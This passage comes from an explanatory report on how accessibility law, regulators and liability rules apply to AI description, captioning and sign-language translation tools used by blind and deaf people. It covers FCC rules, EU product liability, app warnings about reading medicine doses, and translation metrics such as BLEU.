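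The same comments show that a service can follow the rules without giving access. The organisations had heard of patients who went without captions on medical video calls because the clinic's staff didn't know the feature existed. The platforms had captions that complied with FCC rules, and a limit on caption errors would not have helped these patients.

### A requirement that came before the technology

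The FCC allowed automatic relay before it had a standard for the technology. Its *Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) recounts how it did the reverse with emergency graphics on television.

When a storm approaches, a TV station may show a small radar map in the corner of a film or game show. In 2013 the FCC adopted a rule requiring stations to convey such information in speech on a secondary audio channel for blind viewers. This was straightforward for text crawling across the screen, which software can read aloud. But a radar map is a moving picture with no text behind it, and broadcasters reported that they had no way to describe one automatically.

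The FCC waived this part of the rule on 26 May 2015, the day it was due to take effect, and has granted seven successive waivers in all. The American Council of the Blind and the American Foundation for the Blind didn't object to the first and joined the broadcasters in requesting the next two, partly to allow time for a technical solution. In 2023 they opposed a fourth because they saw too little effort to find a solution, and asked that station staff describe the maps in the meantime. The FCC granted the waiver anyway because it feared that stations would drop the maps rather than risk a penalty.

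That fear had some basis. When the waiver lapsed in November 2024, the broadcasters' association reported that many large station groups had stopped showing the maps, which took information away from sighted viewers without giving blind viewers any more. The FCC then renewed the waiver retroactively. Yet in its six quarterly reports since 2023, the association had not identified any occasion when a station needed the waiver, and the FCC notes that the association did not explain the discrepancy.

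Uncertainty about the rule may explain this. According to a 2017 joint report by the broadcasters and the two blind organisations, it was "exceedingly rare" for a map to convey anything that the text crawl left out. Stations may already have been giving blind viewers the essentials without knowing whether this satisfied the rule. Gray, a large station owner, said the same uncertainty made its suppliers hesitate to invest in AI descriptions that the FCC might later reject.

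In April 2026 the FCC proposed that a station would comply if the crawl gave information "duplicative of or equivalent to" the map and if software or a person read the crawl aloud. The two blind organisations tentatively supported this, on condition that blind viewers get the same emergency information as sighted ones. They also pointed out that the old rule had never required automation, so staff could have described the map all along. The FCC considered staff descriptions too burdensome to require in every case.

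*FCC Amends Audible Crawl Rules for Broadcasters* (Butts, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the FCC had amended its audible crawl rule. How much the change protects blind viewers depends on what "equivalent" means. A crawl may give a tornado warning for the whole county until eight o'clock, while the map shows the storm heading for one town. The broadcasters' draft guidance recommends running the crawl at least every 10 to 15 minutes while the map is on screen. A storm moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 10 to 15 kilometres in that time. A clearer rule would list the details the speech must include, such as the place, the time and what to do, and set a maximum interval between updates.

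The episode supports delaying only the parts of a requirement that technology cannot yet meet. The FCC had a workable substitute from the start but took 13 years to propose writing it into the rule. It could have required spoken text at once, with a stated test for equivalence, and added descriptions of the maps when software could produce them. By 2026 one company, Bridge Multimedia, was offering to turn weather maps into speech using AI with human review.

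### Newer rules in Europe, Canada and the United States

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers specific products and services, including smartphones, computers, ticket machines, e-books, banking and online shops. Companies can use European standards to show that they comply. For television, the act requires services to transmit subtitles and audio description in full, with adequate quality for accurate display, and in time with the programme. Like the American caption rule, this requirement sets no numerical threshold. It is mainly about delivering the subtitles intact, which a service can do even when the broadcaster's subtitles contain a wrong word.

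The act does not list description apps as such, but it requires the phone they run on and the online shop that sells them to be accessible. A blind person therefore has a right to buy such an app without sighted help, but the act does not limit how often the app may misread a label.

Canada has gone further towards covering AI itself. In 2025, the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada published a standard on accessible and equitable AI systems. It calls for disabled people to take part at every stage from design to monitoring, and for organisations to prevent AI from treating them unfairly. The standard is voluntary unless a law or regulation adopts it, and it mainly sets out processes like these rather than error limits for particular tasks. Participation could still improve reliability. For example, blind testers would probably have asked early on for directions relative to the user's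 hand instead of "top left of the image".

In the United States, the Justice Department adopted a rule in 2024 requiring state and local governments to make their websites and apps conform to WCAG, with a first deadline in April 2026 for larger bodies. The department has since delayed the rule, and opponents have challenged the delay in court. The delay also affects AI assistants, because blind people may use them to read documents that remain inaccessible. If a city publishes a tax form as a scanned image, a screen reader finds no text in it, and a blind resident may ask an AI app to read it. A screen reader would speak the exact figures from a properly made form, while the app's reading may contain an error the resident can't detect.

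### Whom the rules bind

Most of these rules apply to whoever publishes content or provides a service, and few of them limit errors in numbers.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Numerical limit on wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| US television captions | Broadcasters and programme suppliers | None |
| Canadian live captions in English | Broadcasters | NER score of at least 98 |
| US relay calls | Certified relay providers | None yet |
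| Effective communication | Governments and businesses open to the public | None |
| WCAG, where a law adopts it | Website and app owners | None, though every criterion must be met |
| European Accessibility Act | Suppliers of listed products and services | None |

An American pharmacy has to communicate effectively with the man with the tablets, for example by supplying a label in braille, large print or speech, which may mean he doesn't need the app. If the pharmacy doesn't do this, he photographs the box, and none of the rules in the table limits how often the app may answer "100 mg" when the box is marked 200 mg. Product liability and medical device law may apply to the app's maker, but they were not written to guarantee equal access.

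One reason to regulate the pharmacy first is that it knows the dose and can supply the right information at little cost, while the app has to work it out from a photo. But nobody has a duty to describe most of what people photograph at home, such as a stain on a blanket, the contents of an unlabelled jar or the mould on a piece of cheese. The assistant is often the only source of information about these things, and rules about content can't help.

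An assistant can also weaken the duty to communicate effectively, because a clinic may be tempted to skip the interpreter if its deaf patient has a captioning app on her phone. Justice Department rules forbid organisations from requiring disabled people to bring someone to interpret, but the rules were written with human companions in mind, so it is less clear how they apply to software. If the clinic relies on her app, it does so without checking whether the app can transcribe the names of her medicines correctly.

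Relay calls are the main exception to the gap, because the company behind the assistant needs the FCC's certification and depends on its payments. When the deaf woman phones her clinic through a certified service, the FCC can test the captions and could one day withhold payment if they are bad. The relay rules cover only the call, so they don't apply when she reads captions on the same phone in the consulting room the next day, even if the same recogniser produces them and the nurse gives her the same instruction.

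## Whether an imperfect assistant is better than none

A strict reliability requirement may keep an assistant off the market, leaving blind and deaf people without it. Many of them would rather have an assistant that makes mistakes than none.

### The case for release

The argument for releasing an imperfect assistant runs as follows:

1. Without the assistant, blind and deaf people would often have no access to the information.
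2. They are competent adults who can weigh the risk of a mistake for themselves.
3. Rules meant to protect disabled people have often restricted their lives.
4. Developers should therefore be free to release the assistant, and each user should decide whether to rely on it.

Resolution 2024-08 in the National Federation of the Blind's *2024 Resolutions* (2024) comes close to this position. Members of the Federation, an organisation of blind Americans, adopted it at their July 2024 convention. They reasoned that because so much information is visual, equal access for blind people must include access to documents, images and physical surroundings. They called AI descriptions "enormously helpful" for this and urged Congress and federal agencies to let blind people keep using them "without undue restrictions".

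The restrictions they had in mind concerned other people's privacy. One version of Be My AI would not describe any picture that showed an identifiable feature of a person, even the person taking it. The members accepted that developers should protect such photos from misuse, and they wanted blind people to help write the rules. The resolution doesn't mention wrong answers, so it isn't evidence that the Federation would oppose a limit on them. None of the resolutions the Federation adopted in 2025 and 2026 is about AI description. The Federation also has a tie to one developer, since Be My Eyes' *NFB* announced that Federation members would get access to Be My AI.

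Charli-Jo, who is blind and has worked in assistive technology for four decades, argues in *An Answer-Shaped Object* (2026) that a blind person who asks an AI model about the view from the Eiffel Tower can't compare the answer with the view, only with "nothing at all". Charli-Jo likens such answers to dead reckoning, in which a sailor estimates the ship's position from its speed, its direction and the time elapsed. The estimate is invaluable on the open ocean, but the same margin of error can be fatal in a narrow, rocky harbour.

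### Whether the alternative is nothing

Blind readers who replied to the essay described alternatives that were better than nothing. One wanted to reset a piece of guitar equipment that had a small screen. ChatGPT and similar apps reported problems with the camera angle, advised pressing a button "about two or three times" or gave instructions for a different brand. The reader finished the reset using Seeing AI's older live text reading feature. Another reader said they would need a person to verify an AI's reading of a street sign, and concluded, "I may as well just have another person around".

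For medicines, a talking label is better than an AI app or a neighbour. Some pharmacies attach a radio tag to the bottle, and a device such as ScripTalk reads the label aloud from the tag, so no camera or language model has to interpret the print. The man with the tablets would not need an app to read the dose if his pharmacy had given him such a label. In another 2024 resolution, the Federation's members asked the Department of Veterans Affairs to offer these labels through its free mail-order service for veterans' families. Blind patients who needed them had to use ordinary pharmacies and pay part of the cost.

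The first premise is much stronger for things that no institution has to describe, such as holiday photos and views from towers, where a mistake usually does little harm.

### Whether users can weigh the risk

One can question the second premise without doubting blind people's competence. To weigh a risk, users need some idea of its size, and app makers seldom publish error rates for particular tasks. Personal experience is a poor substitute when users miss many of the errors, as Hong and Kacorri's participants did.

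Experience with easy tasks can also mislead users. Søgaard told Hildebrandt that models do best when the question is simple and the image has clear cues. Someone who tries an app on soup tins, where opening the tin soon reveals a mistake, may come to trust it to read a medicine dose, where mistakes are more likely and harder to notice. Charli-Jo concedes that the people who gain most from these answers may be the least able to tell when the answers are wrong.

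This is a much stronger reason to publish error rates for each task, which leaves the decision with the user, than to ban the app.

The Federation's resolutions contain several examples of the third premise. Some state bills would have required a licensed driver in every fully autonomous car, which would have stopped blind people from travelling alone in one. The National Federation of the Blind (2025) opposed road signs warning of blind pedestrians because they suggest that blind people can't cross a street competently. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) also rejected any attempt to place blindness in "a medical or custodial framework".

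Yet the Federation also supports safety rules. It campaigned for the 2011 American law requiring quiet electric and hybrid cars to emit a sound, and in 2024 it asked the government to extend the rule to heavy vehicles such as buses. Unlike the licensed-driver bills, which would have limited what blind people may do, the sound rule applies to what manufacturers may sell. A limit on misread doses is more like the sound rule. It would restrict users only if developers responded by withdrawing their apps or refusing every question about medicine, so a regulator would need to limit needless refusals as well as errors.

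### How a cheap assistant changes the alternative

Opponents of early release argue that an assistant can reduce the alternatives available. A hospital that can get an AI interpreter for almost nothing has a reason to stop paying human ones, even if the AI is worse. If enough hospitals do this, interpreters leave the profession, and a hospital that still wants one may not find one. The patient's only alternative to the AI is then no interpreter at all, partly because hospitals adopted the AI.

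*Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026), a survey of the research, warns of a two-tier system in which some deaf people get good human interpreters and others get inadequate software. It recommends monitoring whether AI leads to cuts in interpreting budgets. It also predicts that careful use could give deaf people more access and choice.

Both effects can occur together, and a simple model helps to compare them. Suppose a hospital supplies a human interpreter for 60% of deaf patients' appointments and nobody for the rest. Let an appointment be worth 1 to the patient with a human interpreter and 0 with no help. An AI interpreter might be worth 0.4 for arranging a follow-up visit but −0.5 for discussing surgery. With nobody interpreting, the patient and the surgeon both know that they haven't understood each other and can postpone the decision, whereas a fluent mistranslation lets them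 go ahead without noticing the misunderstanding.

| Hospital's policy | Interpreter | AI | Nobody | Average value: follow-up visit | Average value: surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AI only where there was nobody | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| AI also replaces half the interpreters | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| AI for everyone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | −0.50 |

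Let v be the value of an appointment with AI, h₀ the share of appointments that had an interpreter before, and h the share that have one afterwards. If AI covers all the others, patients gain on average when

h > (h₀ − v)/(1 − v)

For follow-up visits the threshold is one third, so the hospital could replace nearly half its interpreters before patients as a group were worse off. For surgery the threshold is 73%, which is higher than the 60% the hospital started with, so the AI does harm even if no interpreter loses any work.

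These values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. The argument for release holds only for tasks where the AI is better than nothing, and only until it replaces too much human help. Some people can also lose out even when the average rises. If interpreters attend 50% of follow-up visits instead of 60%, the average value rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but one patient in ten has lost an interpreter and got software instead.

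Institutions sometimes withdraw human help without any AI to replace it. In 2024 the Federation's members complained that a growing number of Walmart stores were refusing to guide blind shoppers, and that some stores had told shoppers not to return without a sighted assistant. The members didn't blame AI, but a phone app that describes shelves would give a store manager an easy excuse to refuse help.

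### What sign language systems can do

Sign language is a good test of both arguments because interpreters are scarce and translation is difficult. In August 2026 Google released software that turns American Sign Language into English text on its Pixel 11 phone. According to Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026), the phone tracks points on the signer's body and sends only their coordinates to a server, where a model called SL2T translates the movements directly into English. Google trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, with American Sign Language making up about a quarter of it. People can use the software to dictate messages, or to sign replies in Live Transcribe, Google's live captioning app.

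SL2T scored 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a standard test, which is higher than any earlier system. The score uses BLEURT, a trained model's measure of how close each translation is to a reference, so it isn't the percentage of sentences translated correctly. Google's five published examples are mostly faithful, but one turned a "bird of prey" into a creature that "eats grey" and left out its claws. Google attributes the first error to rapid fingerspelling, which is spelling a word letter by letter. Signers often fingerspell the names of medicines, so a similar mistake in a clinic could replace one drug's name with another's.

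Signers who use this tool have an unusual advantage because they know what they meant and can read the English before sending it. A fluent reader would notice the missing claws and the nonsense about eating grey. A signer who finds English hard to read would catch fewer errors, and a conversation leaves little time to check. Glenn (2026), in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*, reported that people could use it free for web searches and messages, which fit the title's description of low-stakes communication.

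General-purpose models from 2025 did far worse than a specialised system at translating sign language. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) compares systems on How2Sign, about 80 hours of American Sign Language recorded in a studio. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4, while the specialised system, Uni-Sign, scored 14.9. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

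Those scores use BLEU, the most common measure in this research, which counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the translation's runs of each length that also occur in the reference, and b is a penalty for being too short,

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

Suppose a nurse signs an instruction whose reference translation is "Do not take it with milk". The dangerous mistranslation "Do take it with milk" gets a BLEU score of about 58. The correct translation "Avoid milk when you take it" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such extremes average out, but similar wording still raises the score more than correct meaning does.

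*Beyond BLEU* (2026) shows that systems kept substantial scores even when the researchers badly corrupted the input. Such a system can fall back on what people usually say, as a caption recogniser can on a noisy line. The researchers propose asking comprehension questions about each translation instead, and tried this on six systems. Asking "Can the patient take the tablets with milk?" would reveal the reversed instruction.

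High accuracy on single signs doesn't mean a system can follow a conversation. USC Viterbi's *New Language Technologies for American Sign Language* (2025) reports 91% accuracy for recognising isolated signs but 36% for identifying the topic of a signed YouTube video, such as news or sport.

Deaf viewers have a harder time checking translation in the other direction, from speech or text into signing by an animated figure, because they can't compare the signing with the speech. In *SignFLIP* (2026), two professional signers rated 15 samples of generated signing. Even if all 15 had been faultless, the true fault rate could plausibly have been as high as 18%. *SignFLIP* also used software to translate the signing back into text and scored the result with BLEU. This method can give a good score to signing that software can translate but people can't understand.

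The British Deaf Association (2025) judged in April 2025 that AI translation from English into British Sign Language appeared to work effectively in narrow settings such as railway station displays. Live AI interpreting wasn't then available in either direction. A deaf translator can check a recorded translation before anyone relies on it, which is an advantage over live interpreting.

### What deaf organisations, interpreters and developers want

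The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD), which represents national associations, has objected mainly to who makes the decisions. In a joint statement, the WFD and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI) expressed concern about how public authorities were deciding where to use signing avatars, or animated signers (WFD and WASLI, 2018). The WFD's 2025 position paper on access to interpreters of International Sign, which is used at international events, maintained that deaf people have the right to decide their own access needs and select qualified interpreters. The paper isn't about AI, but a right to select an interpreter is hard to reconcile with an institution imposing software.

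The European Union of the Deaf warns in its 2025 book *Sign language in the era of Artificial Intelligence* that companies are presenting avatars as cost-effective alternatives to accredited interpreters at a time when the status of sign languages is already fragile.

The British Deaf Association is neither for nor against AI signing in principle. It expects that software could greatly increase the number of websites available in sign language, but it wants deaf signers to make the main decisions and wants a framework for quality and safety. It also notes that, besides translating, an interpreter can ask a speaker to clarify, adapt to a regional dialect and notice when a patient is confused. One deaf contributor asked, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?" If software that only translates replaces an interpreter, translations may be less accurate and fewer misunderstandings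 may be caught.

American users of interpreters also care about more than accuracy. *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, from the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, reports a survey that found nearly equal emphasis on the social side of interpreting and on the quality of the technology. The group called for regulation. It has since become the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (Co-SET), which aims to develop standards for functional equivalence (Co-SET, 2024).

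Interpreters have a stake in the outcome, but they don't all oppose the technology. A contributor to *Technology x Interpreting* (2025), in the American interpreters' magazine VIEWS, expected AI to help with preparation and terminology while the interpreter's job changes.

Developers begin their case with the shortage of interpreters. Chalk (2026), in *The ASL Maths That Stops Broadcasters Before They Start*, estimates that American Sign Language is the first language of about a million Americans and that there are about 10,000 certified interpreters. If each interpreter worked 1,500 hours a year with one person at a time, every signer would get 15 hours a year. The article appeared on the blog of Signapse, which sells AI signing, but independent researchers also describe a shortage. Tran, Ladner and Bragg, in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, wrote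 that interpreting falls short of deaf people's needs and that what deaf people require of automatic translation was poorly understood.

Even developers accept limits on where these systems should be used. Signapse calls human interpreters "a requirement" at highly technical live events. *ReSCUE* (2026), which presents a live translation system for continuous signing, cautions against replacing qualified interpreters with such systems where safety or legal rights are at stake, unless a person oversees them. It adds that accuracy can vary between regional variants and signing styles. Deaf organisations and developers therefore agree more about surgery and courtrooms than their general attitudes to AI suggest. They have more to settle about everyday uses and who decides which uses count as everyday.

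### Hospitals that replace the interpreter in the room

Many American hospitals now connect patients to a human interpreter by video instead of booking one to attend in person. Late at night in a small town, this can provide an interpreter when none would otherwise be available. But some hospitals have also used video when patients asked for an interpreter in the room.

In 2017 a federal appeals court heard a case brought by two deaf patients against Florida hospitals where the video equipment had often failed. The court ruled that it was enough for the patients to show that the lack of a suitable aid had impaired the exchange of medical information. They didn't have to prove bad treatment or recount exactly what they had failed to understand.

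This history supports the claim that a cheaper service can displace a better one as well as fill gaps, but it doesn't show to what extent AI would do the same. When a video link freezes, everyone in the room can see it, and the patient can insist on another interpreter. A mistranslation by AI may go unnoticed, so a hospital could receive fewer complaints after switching to a worse service and take this as proof that the switch succeeded.

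There is no well-documented case of a hospital replacing its sign language interpreters with AI, and deaf organisations are mostly warning about what could happen. The closest case is captioned phone calls, where software now does work that human captioners used to do, and deaf organisations are asking for a right to switch back to humans. A clinic could already try something similar with signing by handing a deaf patient a phone that captions the doctor's speech and turns the patient's signing into text. The patient would then read the diagnosis in English, which may be her second language, whereas an interpreter would have signed it.

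### Tools that people choose and tools that institutions impose

A blind man who uses an app at home gets the benefit and most of the risk, and he can stop whenever he likes. When a hospital replaces a deaf patient's interpreter with AI, it saves the fee while the patient bears most of the risk, so the hospital has a reason to accept errors that the patient would not.

The National Federation of the Blind treats personal AI apps differently from the accessibility that others are required to provide. In 2024 its members wanted few restrictions on the AI apps that blind people use, but in a resolution on digital maps they insisted that visual interpreting services are no substitute for obeying accessibility law. In 2025 they complained about outdated braille on public signs and wanted certified proofreaders to check it, even though experienced readers could often work out the meaning. These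 positions are compatible, since someone can reasonably accept a rough guess from their own phone and still expect public signs to be right.

But a misread dose does the same harm whoever chose the app, and choosing an app doesn't help anyone notice its mistakes. Choice does change what the assistant should be compared with. A tool that people choose has to be better than what they would otherwise use, which may be nothing, whereas one that an institution imposes has to be as good as the service the institution owes them. Suppose a patient is misled about 0.5% of instructions with an interpreter and about 3% with an AI system. She may sensibly use the AI at a bus stop, where no interpreter would come. A hospital that replaced the interpreter with the AI would make her six times as likely to be misled about each instruction.

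Two standards are therefore justified, but the looser one should still impose some requirements. People can accept a risk only if they know about it, so developers of tools that people choose to use should at least publish how often the tools make serious errors in each task. A limit on errors that are both grave and practically impossible to notice, such as reading out a wrong but plausible dose, is reasonable even for an app that everyone uses voluntarily.

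It can be unclear whether someone has chosen a tool. A patient who accepts an AI interpreter because a human one would take three days to arrive has agreed to it, but under pressure. A practical test is whether she could refuse without losing or delaying the appointment. By that test, a clinic also imposes a tool when it declines to book an interpreter and leaves her to use the captioning app on her own phone.

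Some imposed tools add access without taking any away. A railway cannot book an interpreter for a platform change two minutes before departure, so a signing display there does not replace one. Signed versions of medicine leaflets, which the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim promotes in 3BL Media's *When Words Stay Silent*, can also help people who struggle with the print. The company could and should have a deaf translator check each recording, because a single mistake would reach everyone who watches it.

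Deaf patients sometimes prefer software to a human interpreter for the sake of privacy. Deaf communities are small, and a woman may not want an interpreter she knows socially to learn that she is pregnant. A contributor to the British Deaf Association's discussions saw such confidentiality as a possible advantage of AI. However, in a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 73% of all respondents, disabled or not, preferred humans to chatbots when private information was involved.

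A hospital that respects the patient's choice still has to guard against translation errors, because the doctor also relies on the translation and hasn't accepted that risk on the same terms. Before an operation, the doctor could ask her to explain the plan in her own words and have a remote interpreter from another region confirm only the points her consent depends on.

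## Who answers for an undetected error

Suppose the blind man's box holds 84 tablets of 200 mg, enough for 12 weeks at one a day. His app reads the strength as "100 mg", so he takes two a day to get the 200 mg his doctor prescribed. When the box runs out after six weeks, he phones the pharmacy and learns that he has been taking a double dose, which may explain the night he spent in hospital.

Some real errors come to light in much the same way. *It's trained by non-disabled people* includes a March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision Americans who use AI to describe images. One respondent discovered a mistake by calling the pharmacy when a prescription seemed to be taking far too long to finish.

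### The chain behind a wrong dose

At least five parties might have prevented the overdose, and each has a defence.

| Party | What it could have done | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to abstain when digits are unclear | It supplied a general model, not a medicine reader |
| App maker | Tested the app on medicine labels and asked for a second photo | It told users not to read doses with the app |
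| Device maker | Given better help with aiming the camera | It didn't write the app |
| Pharmacy | Supplied a talking label | It dispensed the right tablets |
| User | Asked a person to read the box | He had no way to see that the answer was wrong |

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues say three of these parties can improve an assistant's answers: the model's developers, the app's developers and the users. The pharmacy could have acted before any of them, and accessibility law may have required it to.

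One company can fill several of these roles. If the man uses VoiceOver on an iPhone, Apple made both the phone and the assistant. If he uses Be My AI on the same phone, Be My Eyes built the app and OpenAI's model processes the photo. In Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), iPhone users agree that Apple is not responsible for product liability claims about the app.

American courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose an app reads a million doses a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Its users miss half of those errors, and one missed error in 100 causes an injury costing $20,000. The yearly harm is

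1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $500,000

If asking for a second photo prevented 80% of the injuries, it would be worth adding at any cost below $400,000 a year, including users' time. Users could also prevent the injuries, which cause $500,000 of harm, by having a person check every reading, but if each check took a dollar's worth of time, the checks would cost them $1 million. On these invented figures, the app maker can prevent most of the harm more cheaply than its users can, which is a reason to hold it responsible.

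### What the warnings exclude

Be My Eyes gives the clearest warning. On its help page *Using Be My AI*, the company tells users, "Do not use Be My AI for scanning medicines, reading dosages". Its terms also rule out using its services in emergencies, to check food for allergens, to cross the street or to replace a white cane. The company adds that its services "have not been tested or approved" for critical, high-risk uses.

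Apple's footnote about VoiceOver is less specific. Apple rules out "high-risk situations" and medical treatment but doesn't mention labels. It gives a similar warning for Sound Recognition, its sound alert feature, according to a copy of the text on the annotation site Hypothesis. Meta warns in the safety guide for its Ray-Ban Display glasses that they "should not be used for critical or life-saving activities".

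Google's warnings vary by product. *Use image descriptions in TalkBack*, a help page for Android's screen reader, cautions that generative AI "is experimental, so some results may be inaccurate". The help page for its Lookout app, *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings*, lists poor light and blur as causes of bad results but doesn't rule out any use. Google's help page *Sound Notifications* offers alerts for smoke alarms and sirens but doesn't warn against relying on them. A deaf person choosing between an iPhone and an Android phone could easily conclude that Google's alerts are safer, when the companies' warnings may differ only because of their legal advice.

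OpenAI's warning not to rely solely on the accuracy of output applies to everything its models produce. *User Must Not Solely Rely on Output Accuracy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records such a clause in OpenAI's terms as of July 2026. ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 282 of the 352 platforms it follows.

The warnings about medicines date from the first tests of these models with blind people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a trial of Be My AI that began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and had grown to 16,000 by September. One tester recalled that the app "very confidently" reported a menu item that wasn't there. OpenAI wrote that errors became noticeably rarer and less severe during the trial, but gave no rates. It judged the model unfit for any medical function, and Be My Eyes warned testers not to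 read prescriptions with the app. The model is now outdated, but the trial is evidence that both companies knew before the general release that the app could be confidently wrong.

### Whether a warning moves the risk to the user

A company that warned a blind man not to read doses with its app can argue that he is responsible if the app misreads one. Anyone who respects blind people's right to judge risks for themselves has reason to accept that an adult who knowingly takes an avoidable risk should bear the loss. But this principle applies only if the man understood the warning, could have followed it, and had another way to learn the dose, and these conditions are often not met.

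It is doubtful that most users have understood the warnings and taken them seriously. In the survey, 39 of the 86 respondents would almost always or most often rely on AI to read a medication label. They may not have known about the warnings, or may have decided to take the risk. Terms of service are long, and a user may accept them years before photographing a box of tablets. Their emphasis can also depend on sight. Be My Eyes prints important passages in bold, and in its February 2026 update it explained that it now marks them with asterisks for screen reader users.

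Even users who remember the warning don't learn from it how large the risk is, and a company that has not tested the app for this use can't tell them.

Some warnings are impossible for a blind person to follow without sighted help. To avoid photographing medicines, a blind person has to know which objects are medicines. Someone who finds a small bottle may use the app to learn what it is, and the answer may well include a name and a strength. Be My Eyes also requires users to "evaluate the accuracy of any Output", and Meta advises people using walking directions to compare them with their surroundings and defer to posted signs.

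Users' access to an alternative varies more. Be My Eyes urges users to have a person review important results, and they can call a volunteer from within a Be My AI chat. But its terms forbid using any of its services for critical health purposes, or sharing health information with ordinary volunteers. The man would therefore break the terms by showing his tablets to an ordinary volunteer. Changing apps wouldn't help him avoid such clauses, since most platforms have them.

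People also have reasons to avoid human help. In the survey, 56% would mostly or always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, while 54% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Reading a medicine label involves both privacy and safety.

The argument that the man was warned is strong if he had a talking label on the bottle and used the app to save a minute, but weak if the pharmacy gave him only a printed label and he was alone at night. A court can also divide the loss. If his injury cost $20,000 and the court found him 30% responsible, the other parties would owe him $14,000.

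A warning in the terms also leaves the app's behaviour unchanged. An app maker that considers dose reading too dangerous could have the app ask for a second photo or offer a human helper whenever it recognises medicine packaging. Either step would keep the information available to users who would lose access to it if the app refused outright.

### Advertising the excluded uses

A warning against a use is less convincing when the company that issued it also promotes that use. Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* advertises "Confidence in every step" and glasses that help people "navigate". A reader who takes those words literally will use the glasses while walking, an activity for which the safety guide instructs users to compare the glasses' information with posted signs.

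Apple promotes VoiceOver for reading personal records. This doesn't directly contradict its warning, but personal records include prescriptions and hospital letters that set out a dose. Google's *Sound Notifications* gives a beeping smoke alarm as its first example of a useful alert.

Users can also give more weight to a trusted organisation's recommendation than to a warning in a footnote. An older review of Lookout by the American Foundation for the Blind called its text mode great for scanning a medicine bottle (AFB). Black Country Healthcare's *Live Transcribe and Notifications (Google)*, a page on a British health service site, promotes Google's alerts as a way to learn of "potential risky situations". It is hard to say that someone who follows this advice deliberately ignored a warning.

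### Medical device law

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or lessen the effects of a condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent largely from labels and advertising. A company that warns against medical use therefore cautions its users and also strengthens its case that the FDA's rules don't apply.

The FDA has a category for electronic vision aids, which turn images of objects into sound or touch for medical purposes. It puts them in its lowest-risk class, and makers normally don't need FDA review before selling them. So an app that fell into this category could reach the market without any test of how often it misreads a dose. The rules are stricter for a vision aid that turns camera images into electrical patterns on the tongue. Its maker must supply clinical evidence, partly because the device could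 harm the mouth and partly to show that it helps.

The FDA regulates hearing aids as medical devices, and in 2024 it authorised software that turns Apple's AirPods Pro earphones into hearing aids. It usually doesn't regulate general-purpose captions and sound alerts this way. The same phone can therefore run an FDA-reviewed feature for amplifying a nurse's voice and an unreviewed one for transcribing it.

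The EU's definition of a medical device is broader because it includes software meant to compensate for a disability. An app built for blind people arguably fits, regardless of what its maker says about medicines. But most software that doesn't inform diagnosis or treatment falls into the lowest-risk class, where the maker certifies its own product. Software meant to inform treatment usually needs an outside assessment, so a maker has a reason to exclude reading doses from the product's stated purpose.

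### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised product liability rules, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), are more promising for the man with the tablets. They provide for liability without fault, so he wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the revised directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers. Both the developer of an AI system and a company that puts its own name on another's product count as manufacturers (DataGuidance). A user harmed by an undetected error could therefore have a claim against the app maker and, if the model was a defective component, against its developer. This applies even if the app was free, provided a business supplied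 it.

Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* explains that, under these rules, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also can't exclude this liability by contract. Be My Eyes has users waive all claims over AI output and otherwise caps its liability at $10,000, but neither term would defeat a valid claim under the directive. The man's own carelessness could still reduce his compensation.

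Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its foreseeable uses and the specific needs of the group it is meant for. That should make it harder to blame a blurred photo on a blind user. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, the best of four models identified products correctly in 98% of good photos taken by blind people, but only 75% of photos with faults such as blur or bad framing. An app maker can foresee such photos. However, the directive gives no acceptable error rate, so the parties would have to argue whether one wrong dose in 1,000 is a defect. A published reliability requirement would give the court a standard to measure the app against.

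Proof is the hardest part of the man's claim. Be My Eyes deletes Be My AI chats after 30 days unless the user chooses to keep them, and he discovered the error after six weeks. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, but not evidence the company has deleted. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The man would still need some evidence that the app said "100 mg".

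An app maker might also reply that its answer was information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The revised directive also excludes information as such. But the man is complaining that software failed to process his photo correctly, which looks much more like a malfunction than like a columnist's mistake.

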